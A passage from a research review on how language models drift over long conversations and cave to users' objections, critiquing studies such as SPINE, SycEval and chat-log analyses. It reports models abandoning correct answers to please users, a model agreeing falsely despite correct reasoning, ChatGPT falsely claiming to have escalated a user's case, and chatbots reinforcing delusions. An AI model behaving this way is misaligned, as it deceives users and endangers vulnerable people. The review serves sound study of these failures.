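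The size of the effect depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. The main judge measured an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across the sessions, but judges from five model families disagreed even on whether the drift was positive or negative. They did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

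### When two models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Debates between copies began in a similar place and then moved towards a region characteristic of the model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these regions attractors. The pattern persisted when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

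The main statistic adds less than it seems to. For each model, the researchers took the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of its own final replies. They treat a result above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate. But for any two sets of points A and B,

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where *W* is the spread of a set and μ its centre. Dividing by *W*(A) therefore gives more than 1 whatever the models do. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table scored less than that. The separating paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the attractors exist.

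When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive remarks. A human user would normally interrupt such a loop by changing the subject or asking for something.

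### Ten turns of accumulating constraints

Kawada's puzzles allow a stricter test, because a solver program can check every answer against everything the user has said. The 816 test puzzles add one to three constraints per turn. If the recorded constraints cannot all be satisfied, a repair procedure finds a minimal conflicting set. For example, "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" cannot all hold, though any two of them can. The model receives this set and tries again, up to twice. If the recorded constraints are consistent but the answer violates them, the model is told only that there is a conflict, not which constraint it broke.

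With repair, gpt-oss-120b had an overall accuracy of 63%, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Even with repair, its accuracy fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Almost all the remaining errors were answers that contradicted a sound record. The design of the puzzles and the lack of specific feedback probably both contributed to this. Repair succeeded for 66% of Qwen3-8B's answers that left something out, but for only 4% of those that contradicted the record.

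Kawada describes these errors as forgotten commitments. But the repair procedure gave the model the current record at every turn, so it did not have to find the constraints in old messages. The puzzles also get harder. They add about 1.7 constraints per turn, so there are roughly ten times as many at turn ten as at turn one. If each constraint counted as a step in the constant-error formula, accuracy at turn ten would be

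$$0.93^{10} = 0.48$$

Most of the fall to 40% can therefore be explained without forgetting. Constraints that interact are harder still. The same model got 87% of scheduling answers right but only 36% of seating answers, where moving one guest affects the neighbours. Testing the model with all the constraints in a single message would show how much of the decline comes from the conversation.

### Discussion and reading that change a model's views

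A user may also expect a model to keep its stated position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, then asked again after the models had either debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests with another model or read political texts. They also set tasks in which the choice of action implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. The table shows how often the view or the action changed.

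| Model | Debate, stated view | Debate, action | Reading, stated view | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

When the other model used deliberate persuasion, GPT-5's stated views changed up to 72.7% of the time. These changes came within the first few turns, while changes in its actions kept increasing up to the tenth. When GPT-5 did its own research on the web instead of reading a supplied text, its stated views changed only 1.7% of the time.

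The paper's abstract says that the models' actions changed in line with their stated views, but the two matched only loosely. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated views, and DeepSeek did the reverse.

The large figures for debate also need some caution. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed, so a model might easily answer either way. A model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions with nothing in between. And some changes may be reasonable, since a good argument about a moral dilemma is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The changes after reading are harder to defend when a user has only asked the model to read a book, not to adopt its author's politics.

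### What each explanation predicts

If decaying attention causes drift, an instruction should weaken as more text follows it, whatever that text is about, and the model should return to how it would behave without the instruction. This explanation fits the fading of sarcastic and cold personas. It cannot explain the drift on the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues gave those models no system prompt that could fade. It also doesn't explain why a chatbot would adopt its partner's instruction, or why real coding sessions changed a model's style more than filler of the same length.

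Another explanation is that the assistant character is poorly defined. Ko and Geiping cite an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that training leaves large gaps in this character, which the model fills with patterns from other text. If so, models should behave steadily in ordinary tasks like coding, drift more in unusual conversations, and differ in where they drift. The results fit all three predictions. But the explanation also requires the default character to be strong enough to pull sarcastic personas back and weak enough to give way when a user talks about grief. Unless someone specifies in advance which conversations weaken the character, the explanation can fit almost any outcome.

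Competing context is the explanation that the model moves towards whatever the rest of the conversation resembles. It best explains the adopted instruction, the debates between different models, the changed political views and the influence of the latest message. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which the model attends to its earlier replies and copies their patterns, though it does not claim to prove that this causes the errors. Competing context does not easily explain the results with sarcastic personas. After 50 sarcastic replies, the context should encourage more sarcasm, yet the models became milder.

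These causes could act together. Researchers could separate the first from the third by keeping conversation length fixed and varying whether the intervening text agrees or conflicts with the instruction. If attention decay is the main cause, the instruction's effect should weaken about equally in both cases.

### Would a user notice?

Some of these tests measure failures that any user would see, such as a reply in English to someone who asked for French, or a seating plan that breaks a rule. Others are further from what users see. *SPASM* (2026) defines drift as the distance between the embeddings of a model's first and later answers to the same question. That distance can increase after a harmless change of wording, and it may hardly change when an added "not" reverses the meaning. A position on the Assistant Axis is also ambiguous, because the characters of an angel and a demon are about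 equally far from the assistant.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of three open-weight models with those of GPT-4.1 as a conversation went on. The gap levelled off instead of growing, and reminders of the user's goal reduced it. Much of the gap may reflect differences in how the models write, which would be present from the first turn. The scores that a judge model gave for the quality of the replies stayed level or rose slightly.

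Dongre and colleagues also argue that something pulls the models back towards a stable level, because a large gap tends to shrink at the next turn. Random variation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Their results still show that drift does not always keep growing, at least over about ten turns.

Ding and colleagues checked for practical consequences. After a real coding session, several Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output one command and nothing else, and some models from other companies wrote far longer replies. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly. When the models continued the coding task itself, the real session helped them use their tools correctly because it contained the file names and error messages they needed. A programmer who cares only about the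 code might therefore not notice that the model had developed a preference for a particular language.

Tests can also miss drift that a user would see. Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may still describe its role correctly when asked directly, even after it has stopped playing that role in ordinary conversation. The simulated student, for example, may say that it has trouble concentrating while telling a long and perfectly organised story about its day.

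## Experiments in which the user disputes the answer

A model may repeat its own wrong count for twenty replies, but also give up a correct answer as soon as a user says "I don't think that's right". To test whether a model gives up correct answers, researchers ask a question with a known answer, object to whatever the model says, and check whether it changes its answer. The objection often contains no evidence, and a model that drops a correct answer in response is being sycophantic.

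In early tests, researchers challenged a model's answer with little more than "Are you sure?" Laban and colleagues put this challenge to ten models on seven tasks in the FlipFlop experiment of 2023. The models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). A changed answer can be better or worse than the original, so that figure alone doesn't show how much harm the challenge did.

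### Two rates and a break-even point

The correct-to-wrong rate, or cave rate *k*, is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The wrong-to-correct rate, or correction rate *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that it puts right. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the objection, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

as Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, sets out.

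Suppose a model caves on 10% of its correct answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. On 100 hard questions it gets 60 right. If the user disputes every answer, the model spoils 6 and repairs 16, so its score rises from 60 to 70. On 100 easier questions it gets 90 right, spoils 9 and repairs 4, and its score falls to 85. Gains and losses cancel when

$$a = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

which is 80% here. Objections therefore do more harm on topics the model knows well. At 90% accuracy, the correction rate has to be nine times the cave rate just to break even.

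A low cave rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that never changes its answers has a cave rate of zero. Lee showed this by altering the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make it keep its answers. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

### An empty objection and a named answer

A user can dispute an answer by only saying that it is wrong or by supplying a different one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested these separately. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different second messages.

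| User's second message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |

The bare objection gave a cave rate of 60% and a correction rate of 15%. With those rates, objections would help only a model that started below 20% accuracy, and this one started at 59.5%. The objection made the model abandon its answer without giving it anything better to say. (The ten correct answers lost in the last row are probably mostly scoring errors, as Tran found with a similar message.)

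In tests with multiple-choice questions and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, Gupta and colleagues also found that naming an answer had a large effect in both directions. After a bare objection, the model changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones and 12% of its wrong answers to correct ones. The first figure rose to 44% when the user also named a wrong option, and the second rose to 78% when the user also named the correct one.

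### Do short replies hide self-correction?

Lee varied how much the model could write before its final answer, and came to a more favourable view of objections. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC (school science), and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table gives the results for both sets of questions.

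| Model and questions | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
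| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

When longer replies were allowed, the models corrected far more errors, while the cave rate changed much less. Lee concludes that short reply limits mainly hide self-correction. The exception was OLMo-2 7B on the science questions, where accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, though this could be due to chance. Its accuracy of 76.6% was just above its break-even point of 74.2%.

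However, the objection itself may not have caused these gains. Lee read the model's first answer directly from its next-token probabilities, so the model could not reason until it replied to the objection. A neutral request to think the question through, which Lee did not test, might have helped just as much. In an ordinary chat, a model can usually reason before its first answer, which leaves fewer errors for an objection to fix.

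The four-option format is also one reason why Lee's results look so much better than Tran's. A model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another option at random will be right a third of the time, whereas a random new answer to an open trivia question will almost never be right. Random switching can't explain all the corrections, because the correction rate of 43% is higher than the model would get by switching every wrong answer at random. Another reason for the difference is that a model can work out the answer to a maths or science question, while writing more is less likely to help it produce a name it never learned.

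The wording of a reply also doesn't reliably show whether a model has caved. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to the MMLU objections with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only 20% of its correct answers. Models can cave even when they are confident. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

### Two confounds in a standard benchmark

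SycEval, a widely used test from 2025, compares objections made after the model answers with objections included in the first message. On maths questions, it found a sycophancy rate of 61.75% for objections in the first message and 56.52% for later ones, and attributed the difference to timing.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a user who objects before the model has answered must name an alternative answer. In the two milder of SycEval's four strengths of objection, objections made after the model's answer don't name one, so the comparison varies both the timing of the objection and whether it names an answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a later objection that names an answer, and tested it on small open-weight models. When both early and later objections named an answer, the early ones produced less agreement with the user in three of five comparisons, the opposite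 of SycEval's result. The other two comparisons were both on Qwen3-4B.

The second problem is an instruction that makes the replies easier to grade. SycEval's objections end by demanding the correct answer in a "CONCISE response". When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction to the original question, Llama 3.1 8B adopted the user's answer 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-4B's rate hardly changed. In a multiple-choice version with slightly different wording, the move raised this rate by 19 points in one model and lowered it by 8 in another. The choice of template can therefore change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

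The audit undermines SycEval's conclusion about timing and weakens model rankings based on a single template. Lee's results weaken the claim that objections lower overall accuracy in tests that cut replies short or counted only the correct answers that models gave up. Neither study casts doubt on the finding that models cave when users object. Every model that Gupta and colleagues tested caved at every strength of objection, and longer replies did not consistently reduce caving in Lee's tests.

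### Objections that continue for many turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against a user who never gives in, played by Claude Sonnet 5. After each reply, Claude chose one of 24 tactics, such as insisting that everybody knows the claim is true, and wrote a one-sentence argument it had not used before. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapsed by stating the user's false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

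There were 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 that rested on a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | False facts: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
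| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

These percentages can only rise, because a collapsed conversation stays collapsed. To see whether pressure wears a model down, we have to look at the conversations that had not yet collapsed. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 27% of its remaining conversations about false facts between turns 6 and 10, but in only 17% between turns 21 and 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 34% and 7%. The risk therefore falls later on, perhaps because the remaining questions are the ones where the model is least likely to change its answer. Many collapses still happen after turn 5, so a five-turn test misses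 them.

By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with an adaptive simulated user and in 20% of those with prewritten objections. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals and 22% of plain objections, but the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this comparison of tactics isn't controlled.

The user in SPINE is always wrong, so the test cannot measure how often a model accepts a valid correction, and a model that refused every correction could get a perfect score. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about a fact they had never checked, so the final column is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary use.

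Fifteen models gave up correct answers sooner in a test on climate science. UNESCO and University College London presented the results in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 conference in November 2026. The whole project covered up to 33 models and 13 languages (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that when users repeatedly disputed correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15 models tested this way, and every model eventually gave up correct answers. It also reports that about 80% of these reversals came at the first objection.

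In SPINE, by contrast, only 38% to 57% of the four commercial models' collapses over false facts had happened by turn 5. SPINE's strict definition may explain part of the difference, because a model can concede a lot before it states the false belief as its own. The climate test used objections to correct answers, so, like SPINE, it measures the harm objections cause but not the benefit of correcting errors.

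Researchers at the University of Arizona tested both directions in seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs* (2026) reports that all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. SPINE can't detect this because it stops at the first collapse. Four of the models corrected all their errors when they had a second chance. That is far better than Qwen2.5-7B did when Tran asked it to answer again, possibly because the models in the Arizona study knew enough to fix their errors.

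DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mainly because it often answered with sarcasm that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its ranking is therefore doubtful.

### When the reasoning stays correct

A reasoning model can reach the right conclusion in its private reasoning and still give the user a wrong answer. In one SPINE conversation, the user believed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for 11 turns. In its reasoning at turn 12, the model described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user without the correction. Among the four models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases where the model gave in to the user, depending on the model and the type of question.

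Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, measured this mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer more closely by running Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The model answered a question and then faced eight challenges, including expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions. With reasoning on, when its answer to a general-knowledge question first changed from right to wrong, its reasoning still supported the right answer 51% of the time. With reasoning off, its written working supported the right answer only 13% of the time.

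Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap, but the percentages exaggerate this. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which the model caved from 30% to 12%. Multiplying the figures shows two separate changes:

| Type of caving, as a share of questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Working still supports the right answer | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Working no longer supports it | 26.2% | 5.9% |

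The mismatch became somewhat more common, but its share of all caving rose mainly because the other type became much rarer. Overall, reasoning made the model more reliable when users disputed its answers.

The evidence only partly supports Tang and colleagues' suggestion that the model knew the answer and chose to please the user. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most probable next token immediately after reasoning that ended in the correct answer. But a second judge found no clear conclusion in 13 of 100 such pieces of reasoning. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to match the reasoning wherever the two disagreed, they changed 56% of the general-knowledge answers from right to wrong and only 13% from wrong to right. They attribute this to the reasoning, which by then also contained the user's wrong option. The strong evidence comes from the Qwen3 family. Results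 for GPT-OSS-20B were similar, but it gave in to the user so rarely that they rest on 14 cases in one set of questions and 17 in the other.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict ordinary text, fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example replies, and preference training teaches it to produce replies that people or other models rate more highly. Many researchers blame this last stage for models' tendency to agree with users, because raters often prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them.

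In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small model families whose developers had published a copy of the model from each stage of training. The three tests were SycEval, one of agreement with users' opinions, and one of excessive reassurance in personal advice. After fine-tuning on examples, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished ones. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

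The table shows the rate of caving on SycEval.

| Model | After pre-training | After example replies | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The models caved most often before they had learned to act as assistants. A pre-trained model continues text plausibly, and a correction is a plausible continuation of "I think you are wrong". On the other two tests, the finished models scored higher than the pre-trained ones. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 72% to 94%, and more than half of the increase came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Therefore, no single stage is responsible for all the behaviors called sycophancy.

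Preference training may still have contributed to the sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred replies were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' activations. The example replies were about as sycophantic as the preference data in two of the families, but there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. Other models that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so some of the influence of preference training may be indirect. SycEval's confounds matter less here because every training stage was tested with the same templates, although a template's effect could still change during training.

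Training a model to sound friendly can make it more likely to agree with the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared models with versions retrained to be warm. The warm versions' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. It was also 6.8 points higher on plain questions, so more than half of that gap was a general loss of accuracy.

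### How one model can both cling and cave

In the running-sum experiment on self-conditioning, only the model made statements about the total. In a dispute, the user has just said that the model's answer is wrong and may have offered another. The model can fail in both cases because it continues the conversation in a way that fits the context. The cases differ in the author and content of the misleading text, and in which kinds of continuation training rewarded.

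This account fits the large effect of naming an answer. It also explains why an empty objection is so harmful, since the objection makes the old answer less likely without making the right one more likely. It doesn't explain as well why a model sometimes gives a final answer that contradicts its own reasoning, which is also in the context.

Some errors persist even when the model's earlier replies are removed from the context. Tran took the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and kept asking them. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected three answers. In a fresh chat, without its earlier replies, it corrected none, so those replies don't explain why these errors persisted. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model accepted it for 75% to 95% of the same questions, depending on the wording.

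Models respond differently when a user disputes their answers, and a model can be open to correction without accepting whatever the user says. When Tran told Phi-4 that it was wrong and suggested a false answer, the model abandoned only 8 correct answers in 200 questions. When the suggestion was correct, the model fixed 50 wrong answers.

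## Records of real conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher or a simulated user wrote the user's messages. These experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Logs of real chats are better evidence of how often problems occur. WildChat, a large public set, comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. ShareLM combines conversations with several chat models. AI companies hold far more conversations, but outside researchers rarely get to study them.

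### How much history a reply needs

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 conversations from these two sets, most of them five to ten turns long. Four models answered the user's real messages from the second turn onwards: Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered once with the full history and once with each of four shorter versions. GPT-5 then compared each short-history reply with the full-history one and picked a winner or a tie for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history.

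| What the model could read besides the new message | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here because it includes cases where the short history clearly lost, as long as the margins of error for the two win rates were no more than ten percentage points apart.

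Models given a summary often replied as well as or better than models given the full history, and their replies were about 25% shorter. With the full history, a model sometimes returned to a question it had already answered. In one chat about a method for training neural networks, the user's third question was whether the method would slow learning after the data changed. The full-history reply made eight points, and six of them answered the second question again.

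GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later messages as new requests that stand alone, such as a request to describe a film that Christopher Nolan never made. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% were follow-ups without it ("Reflect on your response"). Removing the model's earlier replies from the history made little difference to its answers to new requests. On follow-ups, GPT-5.2's answers without its earlier replies won only about 30% of comparisons with answers that had them.

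The earlier replies in these histories came from the logs, so other models had written most of them. GPT-4 wrote those in WildChat, and GPT-5.2 may lose little when an older model's answers are removed. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a check using each model's own earlier replies. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS did better without them, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B did worse. The check did not include summaries, so the best result in the table comes only from histories with other models' replies.

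One of the researchers agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of 80 comparisons, which is reassuring about GPT-5 as a judge. But comparing two replies can't measure drift if both have drifted. For example, if the user asked for short answers in the first turn and both replies are far too long, GPT-5 may rate them as tied.

### Errors carried from one reply to the next

Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution", in which an earlier reply makes a later one worse. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations, and it flagged 104 of them (14.3%). In 39 cases GPT-5.2 followed its earlier assumptions instead of the user's latest instruction, in 30 it reused faulty code, and in 27 it repeated a false claim. The flagged replies came from 39% of the conversations, compared with about half if they had been spread at random, so these errors tend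 to occur in the same conversations.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map, and later asks for t-SNE, a different method. GPT-5.2 keeps an old setting in the new code: Jaccard distance, a way of comparing lists of yes-or-no values. The paper calls this a bug and says that t-SNE in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, can't use Jaccard distance. But scikit-learn's t-SNE does accept it, and it suits this kind of data, so the old setting may have been harmless.

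Another of the paper's examples is more convincing. GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart and invented the locations of several software components. The user objected and pasted in the correct commands. The model replied "You're right", corrected the names of the commands, and kept the invented locations.

To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 replies in the three main categories was still flagged. This was almost guaranteed, because a reply can't repeat an error from an earlier reply that is no longer there. Some of the flags would probably also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the same history. The 14.3% is therefore an estimate of how often a judge sees signs of a carried-over error, not of how often earlier replies cause one.

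### Friction in 250,000 conversations

A much larger Stanford University study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), analysed 249,834 conversations with a current commercial product, Claude.ai, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis to protect users' privacy. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals for groups of similar conversations.

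Claude found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. The study counts anything that slows the user's progress as friction, including a vague request or a round of clarification, so this is not a failure rate. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, problems on both sides compounded each other, typically when a vague request led the model to misunderstand what the user wanted. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because of limits on what it could do, and the user alone in 19.4%. Invented information was a source in 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. The published breakdown has no separate figure for drift or contradiction.

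In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to solve the problem. Claude rated the outcome productive if the difficulty led to clarification, better understanding or a better result.

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for something simpler | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question | 67.1% |
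| Repaired the problem directly (all methods) | 61.8% |

Rewording the request without changing its substance worked less well, and 19.8% of those conversations ended unproductively. Users restarted within the same chat in only 0.8% of cases.

These percentages don't show which repair a user should choose. Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, which makes a good outcome more likely whatever they type. In controlled tests, models often give up correct answers when a user objects. Claude had no answer key, so a conversation in which that happened could look like a productive challenge to the model's reasoning.

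Shao and colleagues checked the labels only lightly. For each question, they compared a model's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until all the labels matched. Because they tuned the questions on these ten conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new ones. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions in its programme for outside researchers worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude chats, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Such errors were hard to find because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

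### Failures that users don't mention

Counting user complaints would miss many of a model's failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude labelled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The paper's types of failure include drift, unacknowledged contradiction and the "death spiral", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes as the user repeatedly correcting the model and getting much the same output.

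The 79% is partly due to how short the chats were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message, so the log could not contain a later complaint. Among failures in longer chats, 50% had no clear sign. The most common label was for users who left abruptly, but some of them may have had what they needed.

The models in these logs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old. Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single-message chats, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. This is good evidence that first replies have improved, but it can't show whether the newer models drift or contradict themselves less, since both require at least a second turn.

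### A conversation of a million words

The longest conversations are rare in these samples, and most public information about them comes from people who were harmed. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. This went on for nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that they run to more than a million words.

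When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review. Brooks asked whether that was true, and it said that it had triggered a review manually. A few hours later it told him that people at the company would look at the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to trigger a review, so its claims were false, although they stayed consistent when Brooks challenged them.

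The case shows that a widely used product could reinforce a user's false beliefs for weeks, and that the safeguards of the time did not prevent it. It can't show how common this is, since it became known because it went so badly. It also doesn't show that the length of the conversation was the cause. Brooks had a reason to keep talking once he believed he had made a great discovery, so the length may have been partly a result of that belief. Researchers could test the effect of length by giving the model one of his late messages in a new chat and comparing the replies. The false promise of a review could also have appeared in a short chat, since models often misdescribe their own features.

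Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) document more cases like Brooks's in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy. Messages in which a chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations, though the researchers note that such messages could prolong a conversation or result from its length. Many participants came from a support group, some came through journalists, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of users have such conversations.

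OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so the statement is good evidence that the problem existed. However, it doesn't include a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem starts.

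Later reports describe improvement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in autumn 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the two reports must use different tests or different starting points. The second report gives no starting scores, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users with very different levels of risk. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and the May figures come from conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely to real users.

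### Why simulations and logs differ

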